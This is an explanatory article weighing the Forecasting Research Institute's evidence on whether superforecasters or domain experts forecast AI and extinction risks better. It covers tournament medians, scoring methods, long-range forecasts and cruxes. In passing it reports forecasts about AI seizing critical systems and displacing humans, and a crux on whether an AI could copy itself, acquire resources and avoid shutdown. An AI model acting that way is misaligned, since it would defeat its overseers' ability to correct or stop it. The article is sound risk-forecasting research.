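# Superforecasters or domain experts: the Forecasting Research Institute's evidence on whose AI and existential-risk forecasts to trust

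## Who are the two groups, and how far apart are they?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) develops forecasting methods and applies them to high-stakes decisions. According to *About FRI*, the institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied how well people predict political and economic events for about forty years. Ezra Karger, a research director at FRI, is also an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. He discusses the institute's work on catastrophic risk at length in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

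In 2022 FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which generalists with good forecasting records and specialists in particular dangers estimated the probability of human extinction and lesser disasters. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median generalist gave 0.38%. Few of the people who might use such a number in a budget or a research paper have a well-developed estimate of their own, so they defer, either adopting someone else's probability or giving it a lot of weight in their own. Because the medians are so far apart, they have to decide which group to defer to.

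### Superforecasters and domain experts

The generalists are superforecasters. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran as an entry in a forecasting competition organised by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of online volunteers answered the competition's questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, each year the organisers picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them on teams together. The questions included who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, and whether a country would see protests, mostly with answers due within about a year. Superforecasters tend to stay accurate over time on questions of this kind.

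In FRI's studies, a domain expert is someone recruited for specialist knowledge of a risk, not for a forecasting record. The XPT's experts had published on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate, or had worked on them in industry. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements. Because the labels describe why FRI invited someone, an expert may also be a good forecaster, and a superforecaster may have read a lot about AI.

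Forecasts can be scored only on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning an election and another gives 60%. If the candidate wins, the first person scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, so the bolder forecast does better. If the candidate loses, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, and the more cautious forecast does better. An average over many questions is therefore better evidence of skill than the score from one election.

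The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have resolved, and that the two groups scored about equally on them. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be scored yet, because nobody can confirm before then that humanity has survived the century. If humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to score them.

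### How the tournament worked

Tetlock and Karger applied for funding in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his book *The Precipice*, and people were widely citing its table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. Karger objected that these were one person's numbers and that other published estimates used very different definitions. FRI therefore spent roughly six months wording its questions. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Each main question had versions for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and FRI also asked dozens of shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

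The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, all of them volunteers. (Some of FRI's forum posts print these two figures the wrong way round. One is the post on AI risk that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI, although its own tables list 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.)

Each participant first gave a set of probabilities without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams, mixing experts from all the fields, and the members discussed the questions and revised their numbers. Next, it merged teams of the two kinds so that each side had to answer the other's arguments, and everyone revised again. In the last stage, the teams read what other teams had forecast and why, and each person submitted final probabilities. Participants also wrote out their reasons at every stage, and the whole exercise produced more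 than five million words.

FRI paid for accuracy in two ways. For questions due in 2024 and 2030, it offered prizes payable once the answers were known. For later dates, it used "reciprocal scoring," in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who came closest earned more. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about questions that will not resolve for decades, though it directly rewards knowing other people's opinions. FRI also paid cash prizes for persuasion to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

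### The final forecasts

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 after the last stage. The expert group varies by row. For AI questions, FRI compares superforecasters with only the AI specialists, about thirty people, while the all-causes figures include every expert in the tournament.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
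| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | AI experts (29) | 2.6 | 8 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | AI experts (30) | 9.9 | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | All experts | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | All experts | 11 | 2 |

The experts' and superforecasters' median estimates were almost identical, at about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes outside human control, such as asteroid strikes. Karger takes this as evidence against the idea that experts inflate all small probabilities, but it is fairly weak evidence because both groups could start from the same estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. No comparable estimates exist for AI or for nuclear war, where nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction at about 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.07%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential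 Risks”*, its July 2023 summary of the results, notes that participants with higher estimates for AI risk also gave higher ones, on average, for biological and nuclear risk.

Superforecasters gave low numbers, but they did not expect AI progress to be much slower than the experts did. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2060, against 2046 for the experts. For AI having written three New York Times bestsellers, the dates were 2050 and 2038. The two groups disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

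A survey after the tournament supports the same conclusion. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour or had transformed the world to a comparable degree. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who replied went from 0.225% without the assumption to 1% with it, and the AI experts from 2% to 6%. Both groups became more worried, but a sixfold gap remained even when they assumed the same technology. Only 23 experts answered, and the survey worded extinction more loosely than the tournament had, so the exact multiples deserve little trust. Still, differing views on when such AI will arrive evidently explain only part of the disagreement. In the team discussions, sceptics argued that killing everyone, including people in very remote places, would be logistically difficult, and they expected humans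 to keep AI away from critical systems. Worried participants replied that AI would get control of those systems because it was efficient, and that it could do harm in many ways, including with engineered pathogens.

### Four months of argument

FRI paid for persuasion, but very little occurred. The superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% in the private first round and 0.38% at the end, while the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap between the groups shrank from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, and the ratio fell from 12 to 8.

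All of this limited convergence came from the experts lowering their figure, since the superforecasters also lowered theirs and so moved away from the experts. The experts may have found the sceptics' arguments good. They may also have been reacting to events outside the tournament, and Karger mentions that the growing attention to AI safety at the time could have reassured them. The change is statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.05), meaning that chance alone would produce a shift this large less than one time in twenty. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he would not put much weight on this result, and his own summary was that there "wasn't that much convergence". The calculation treats the forecasts as independent of one another, which is hard to believe of people who had spent months in shared teams, and too much else was going on for the test to isolate the effect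 of debate.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that it would be puzzling for so much discussion to have so little effect if participants had been weighing evidence impartially. They find it less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think, and do so more freely when they will never be shown to be wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The overestimate looks like a bias. The forecasts are more ambiguous, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s would also make extreme forecasts only for the long run.

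The format probably did not help either. Participants argued in written comment threads, and FRI did not require them to spend a minimum number of hours together or steer them towards their disagreements. One participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback. Karger remembers experts citing Ord's book as grounds for a forecast. Superforecasters answered that this was one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion made no further progress. In more productive threads, people conceded that they had missed something. Still, the final medians come from people who had heard the other side's case at length and mostly kept their views, so there is no consensus to defer to.

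### What the gap does to a decision

Whether 0.38% and 3% are close depends on how the forecasts are used. They are less than three percentage points apart, which would be a small difference in an election forecast. In a cost-benefit analysis the ratio matters more, because an expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss. If extinction means the loss of eight billion lives, ignoring future generations, the expected loss is about 30 million lives using the superforecasters' figure and 240 million using the experts'. Forecasts of 50% and 60% for the same disaster are almost four times as far apart in percentage points, but they give expected losses of 4 billion and 4.8 billion lives, a difference that would change few decisions.

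A $100 billion programme that removed a tenth of the AI extinction risk would save about 3 million lives in expectation by the superforecasters' estimate, at about $33,000 each, and 24 million by the experts' estimate, at about $4,200 each. A funder willing to pay $10,000 per life would back the programme only if it believed the experts, while a government willing to pay $1 million per life would back it either way.

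The difference in percentage points matters when the aim is to keep a risk below a fixed level. Karger gives the example of a 5% ceiling on the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe. The experts' forecast of 12% is well above that ceiling and the superforecasters' 2% is below it, so only the experts' forecast would justify action. For AI extinction, both groups' forecasts are below 5%, even though the ratio between them is larger than for catastrophe.

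In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), the economist Matt Clancy asked whether speeding up science is still a good idea if it also lets small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. His model weighs the historical gains in income and health from science against the expected harm from such pathogens, which he based on the XPT's forecasts of biological risk, not AI risk. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, and the median expert gave 10.25%. But the model uses annual risks during a coming dangerous period, and when Clancy derived those, the experts' figure was 20 times the superforecasters' for deaths and 140 times for extinction.

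If extinction is left out, the benefits of science outweigh its harms as long as the new dangers add less than roughly 0.15% a year to expected mortality. Both groups' forecasts are well below that, so the 20-fold difference between them doesn't change the result. The 140-fold difference in their extinction forecasts matters a great deal. In one version of the model, the experts' extinction risk makes faster science undesirable for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' risk, that threshold is vastly higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but someone who accepted the rest of his analysis and preferred the experts could end up opposing the policy he supports.

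Some decisions are less sensitive to the gap between the two groups. FRI also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when the survey after the tournament asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts to reduce these risks.

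## Which group has been more accurate on questions that have resolved?

Superforecasters already had a reputation for beating professionals before the XPT. The best-known evidence was a claim that they were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to classified information. David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, published a leaked version of the result in November 2013. Journalists repeated it for years, and in 2017 researchers from the Good Judgment Project included it in an academic article.

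In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb examined the claim and found that it did not hold up. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two names are forum usernames.) The only study they found supporting it was a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which covered 139 geopolitical questions. The analysts in that study traded on an internal prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the group's probability. The Good Judgment Project tried about twenty ways of combining its volunteers' forecasts into one number. The best method scored 0.15 on a version of the Brier score, which measures error, while the analysts' market scored 0.23, so the best method's error was about 35% lower.

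That winning method gave more weight to volunteers with better past accuracy, more expertise and certain results on psychological tests, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1. When the volunteers traded on their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, but a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Part of the winning method's well-known lead over the analysts therefore probably came from how the forecasts were combined rather than who made them. Nobody knows how much, because nobody has applied the method to the analysts' forecasts.

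The first version of the review wrongly described the winners as superforecasters. A commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Another commenter, Christian Ruhl, doubted that the analysts counted as domain experts, since they picked their own questions and a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble. The 30% figure therefore does not compare superforecasters with domain experts.

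The other evidence available in 2022 was thin. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found in their review, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The main experiment in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compared specialists with other PhD holders who were forecasting outside their own area, though people often remember the book as showing that generalists match experts. The reviewers guessed, with only 40% confidence, that subject knowledge might matter more in a technical field such as machine learning. The XPT began three months later and included questions that could test this.

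### A tie on 38 questions

In September 2025 FRI published its analysis of the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, so the answers were in different units, such as dollars, tonnes and percentage points. To compare people across questions, FRI expressed differences in accuracy in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread around the average.

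Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost identical scores. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. If scores follow a bell curve, a median participant who improved by that much would overtake about 7% of the others.

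FRI also put the questions to educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile. Large differences in forecasting skill therefore show up in scores on these questions. A modest advantage for either XPT group could still have gone unnoticed, because there were only 38 questions and several concerned the same technologies.

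The forecasts that individual participants in both groups made in 2022 did not beat two simple rules. One rule assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

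Forecasters mostly score well on questions like these by expecting little to happen. A group that was good at spotting rare, fast changes would have had few chances to show it, and the overall tie could hide a real advantage in one field. Such an advantage is most likely to appear on the AI questions.

### AI questions and climate questions

Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

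| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly an outcome favours one set of forecasts over another. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would give a combined ratio of about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

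That figure is much too high. All four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved after 2022, so anyone who expected rapid improvement would have done well on all of them. If the four amounted to a single question, the ratio would be about 3 to 1, and the right figure is somewhere in between. FRI also chose these questions from the 38 because the results were surprising, and surprisingly fast progress favours whichever group expected faster progress. The Olympiad question adds another bias, because a question about when something will happen can resolve early only if it happens early. If AI systems had kept missing gold, the question would still be open and the superforecasters would not yet have received credit for it.

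The experts did not do well in absolute terms either. They gave the four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, against 9.7% for the superforecasters, so they too thought that each one would probably not happen. If Olympiad gold by 2025 is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts have a better Brier score than the superforecasters, 0.84 against 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible.

Both groups were far too optimistic about two climate technologies, and the experts were further off on each. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

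In 2022 the experts may simply have expected more change than the superforecasters did, whatever the technology, which made them more accurate only where change was fast. That would explain both these six results and the overall tie. People who believe in a technology may be more likely to choose to work on it, while superforecasters have learned from hundreds of questions that most things stay as they are. If this explanation is right, the experts' better results on AI need not reflect a deeper understanding of AI.

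I would not put much weight on this explanation, because it rests on six questions that FRI chose to highlight. The experts on hydrogen were presumably not the people who forecast MMLU scores, so the same pattern in both fields could have different causes. AI specialists in 2022 did know relevant things that most generalists didn't, such as how reliably language models improved with more computing power.

 

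Someone choosing whose benchmark forecasts to use would have done better with the specialists either way.

Karger had expected something like this. In September 2024 he told Rodriguez and Harris that the results would probably be "muddled", with superforecasters ahead on some questions and experts on others, and that the experts might do better on AI because it was moving quickly. The answers to a couple of questions already looked clear, including the cost of the largest AI training run. The experts had guessed about $65 million, and Karger thought that both groups' forecasts would turn out too low, with the superforecasters' lower still. He also warned that the two groups had not disagreed much about the short run. A flat line and an exponential look alike near the start, and forecasters who give similar short-run numbers get similar scores, whoever is right about the longer run.

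### What LEAP has added since 2025

FRI now collects AI forecasts every month through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys, the experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

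In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP participants how likely it was that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, with similar forecasts from superforecasters and the public.

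How the question resolves may depend on whether it requires the prize to be awarded. Many panellists who gave low forecasts pointed to the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question requires an award, the answer for a given deadline could be "no" even if AI had helped to solve a problem well before then. The only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution, and a similar delay would push the award for any solution found since the survey past 2030. Either way, the result will do little to show which group was more accurate, because their forecasts were similar.

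A similar problem arose with a question on whether the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts and superforecasters both gave this a 50% chance. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count as a "yes" because the company had already released the models.

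The result is clearer for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 question must resolve at that level or higher. A reader noted under the post that the test had only 15 problems, so the experts had expected about two correct answers and the model gave five. FRI compared the result only with the experts' median, so it is evidence that experts still underestimate AI progress, but it doesn't show whether they do so more than superforecasters.

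In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. This measure, called a time horizon, comes from the AI evaluator METR and counts a task's length as the time it takes a skilled human. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, which left more than seven months for AI to pass both medians. The medians are so close that the result will be of little help in judging which group is more accurate.

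The superforecasters' median forecast for when AI would reach eight hours at the 80% level was 2028, and the experts' was 2030. If AI reaches that level by 2028, the superforecasters will have been closer.

### When the superforecasters expect more

The superforecasters also gave the earlier date for when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark comparing AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033.

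FRI's blog post called the superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this question. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, objected to the description. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes participants' reasons from FRI's full report. Many expected an early AI win because they thought the benchmark favoured AI. It has many questions about weather, sport and financial data, the human forecasts are from a single exercise, and FRI tests so many systems that one could pass by luck. Not all agreed, and one superforecaster wrote that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard".

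The objection is a fair point about what an AI win would mean, but it does not count against the superforecasters' accuracy. Forecasters have to predict how a question will resolve, and that includes noticing when a benchmark is easier than its name suggests.

By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that this amounts to parity with superforecasters working as they normally do. LEAP's question was about AI beating superforecasters, not matching them, so it is too early to score the forecasts. If AI clearly beats them before 2029, the superforecasters' date will have been more accurate than the experts'. A simple trend line may again do better than either group.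 In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended the existing rate of improvement and projected parity in late 2026.

The two groups have moved closer together on broader questions. In LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, FRI asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. FRI repeated the question nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. The question hasn't resolved, so these revisions don't show which group was more accurate. The experts revised upwards too, but if recent progress moved the superforecasters, they have in effect conceded that their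 first estimates were too low.

Experts tended to expect more change than superforecasters in the highlighted XPT results from 2022, but the reverse is true of some later forecasts. In the XPT, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. In the 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, both assuming that it arrives before 2100. The dates from the two surveys are not directly comparable, because FRI used a different definition and panel in 2026 and asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that such a system exists. The superforecasters also expect AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while the experts expect 25%.

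The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The groups differed sharply on one of them, about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would be very weak evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by only 99 to 91.

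## Can a short-term record tell us whom to trust about unprecedented events?

A clear win for one group on the short-run questions would have been a reason to trust its extinction forecasts only if people who are good at forecasting benchmark scores and hydrogen prices are also good at forecasting disasters that have never happened. Nobody can check this directly, but FRI could check whether the XPT's more accurate participants tended to be more or less worried about the long run.

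The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quartiles by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared each quartile's median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader who followed the most accurate forecasters since 2022, whether superforecasters or experts, would still not know whether to raise or lower their own estimate of long-run risk.

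The test could have missed a weak link between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk. With about 170 participants, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also has a large effect on scores from only 38 questions, which makes any real link harder to detect.

A year earlier Karger had given Rodriguez and Harris a reason to expect this. He said the short-run questions covered narrow indicators of AI progress and were only weakly tied to outcomes decades away, which also depend on how AI develops over 50 to 100 years and how regulators respond. He found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the least worried third had nearly the same median short-run forecasts, so the events of 2024 couldn't show which group was right.

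### Why rare events defeat scoring

A record of forecasts about rare disasters would be more relevant, but it would take an extremely long time to build up. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.38% chance over a century and another gives it 3%, like the XPT medians for AI extinction. If the century passes without the disaster, the first forecaster had given that outcome 99.62% and the second 97%, a likelihood ratio of 1.027. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right would then favour the lower forecast by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

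Each further case without a disaster multiplies the ratio by 1.027, so reaching odds of 10 to 1 takes 87 independent, comparable cases without a disaster. For a risk estimated over a century, that would mean something like 87 centuries with similar technology. Even then, if the true risk were 3% each time, there would be a 7% chance of seeing no disaster in all 87 cases.

A single disaster would favour the higher forecast by about 8 to 1, enough to cancel out nearly 80 uneventful cases, but nobody could use that evidence if the disaster were extinction.

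FRI has begun testing people on small probabilities with known answers, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike or a bee sting. Karger hopes to work up to harder cases, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Such tests can show whether someone knows the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, but not whether that person understands AI, because the answers come from death records and there are no records of AI catastrophes.

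### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Some evidence comes from long-range forecasts of less extreme events. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders.

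Participants estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that borders would move through secession, force or negotiation. Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists, and nine in the 1997 group specialised in border disputes. The rest were well-educated generalists rather than superforecasters.

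On nuclear weapons, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057 (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists, so they were not just predicting it more often. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Errors grew about 2.5 times faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons.

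The nuclear specialists were ahead at five years and still ahead at 25, which is some reason to think an early advantage can last. But only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers, and participants had about a minute for each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they chose fairly easy questions and that the period was placid.

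They suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the engineering requirements for a bomb are well understood, while no equally solid science explains why borders move. Forecasting human extinction from AI requires both technical and political knowledge. Specialists plausibly have an advantage in predicting how capable AI systems will become, since that is partly a technical question. But predicting how governments and companies will react to dangerous systems is more like predicting border changes, and the study gives little reason to defer to people who build or study AI on that question.

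The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the specialists gave 11% and the others 18%, so the specialists scored better when it didn't happen. The specialists were the less worried group here, whereas in the XPT they were the more worried one. For the next 100 years, however, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate up to 2022 doesn't help anyone choose between their forecasts for the period to 2097.

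The specialists' lead on nuclear war also depends on how history happened to turn out. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the true annual risk in those years was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

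They recommend replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one for extreme risks. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% get similar Brier scores, 0.99 and 0.94, but their logarithmic scores are 5.6 and 3.5. The much larger penalty for the lower forecast gives forecasters a better reason not to dismiss catastrophes. The logarithmic score doesn't reduce the number of uneventful cases needed to tell two forecasters apart, because that number depends on the probabilities themselves.

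### Predicting other forecasters

FRI's main substitute for scoring forecasts against actual outcomes is intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a person predicts other forecasters' answers. The XPT rewarded this with reciprocal scoring, and FRI could calculate the scores as soon as forecasters submitted their answers.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain why asking forecasters to predict each other's answers might reward good thinking about the question itself. In their version, organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. If the teams can't communicate and each expects the other to study the question carefully and answer honestly, each team's best strategy is to study the question carefully too. The argument fails if people expect the other team to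 take a shortcut, such as repeating a well-known published estimate, because their best strategy is then to repeat the same estimate.

An experiment supports the method on questions with known answers. Karger described a study that divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group made forecasts unpaid, another was paid for being close to the truth, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

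According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence for the superforecasters' side. If experts' median forecast for AI extinction is 3%, someone who predicts that median gets a perfect score whether the real risk is 0.01% or 30%. On ordinary questions, predicting superforecasters' answers can stand in for predicting the truth because those answers are usually close to it, but whether they are close on extinction is in dispute.

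Forecasters who give low estimates may also have an easier time guessing a group's median if errors are counted in percentage points. When the median is 3%, a guess of 0.1% misses by 2.9 points and a guess of 30% misses by 27, even though the first is 30 times too low and the second only ten times too high. People often assume that others think as they do, so forecasters with very high estimates would guess too high and do worst.

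The result is also in tension with FRI's later test. People who predicted real events well did not give lower risk estimates, although people who predicted their peers' forecasts well did. Karger and colleagues call intersubjective measures "imperfect proxies" and say they should be trusted only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict real outcomes. That evidence doesn't exist yet for risks decades away.

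### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's view of a long-term risk. If FRI could find questions that resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change the minds of both worried and unworried people, the wait until 2100 would matter less.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents try to work out together why they disagree. Its paper *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a "concerned" group of 11 domain experts and a "skeptical" group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, participants read, discussed the issues in writing and met on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

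By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. FRI counted permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the XPT's. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not to the skeptics' arguments. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

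One of the best cruxes was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar body, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

If METR did find such abilities, the skeptics would raise their forecast from about 0.1% to 1%. But they gave this only about a 1% chance of happening, so it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to how much they expect their forecast to change. The concerned group would become less worried if METR found nothing, because years of progress would then have passed without the abilities they feared.

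FRI notes that a single question could hardly be expected to narrow the disagreement much more. If both sides agreed that one answer would settle the matter, they would probably disagree less to begin with. Several cruxes together might narrow it further, but FRI didn't ask how participants would react to combinations of results. The exact 5% also shouldn't be generalized to experts and superforecasters in general, because it comes from only 22 people chosen for their strong disagreement.

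Much of the disagreement was about events after 2030. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics a 30% chance, of a broader set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including huge falls in population or well-being.

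The skeptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants reasoned from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Good forecasts about 2030 would not show which is the better precedent for an AI more capable than people.

### Who took part

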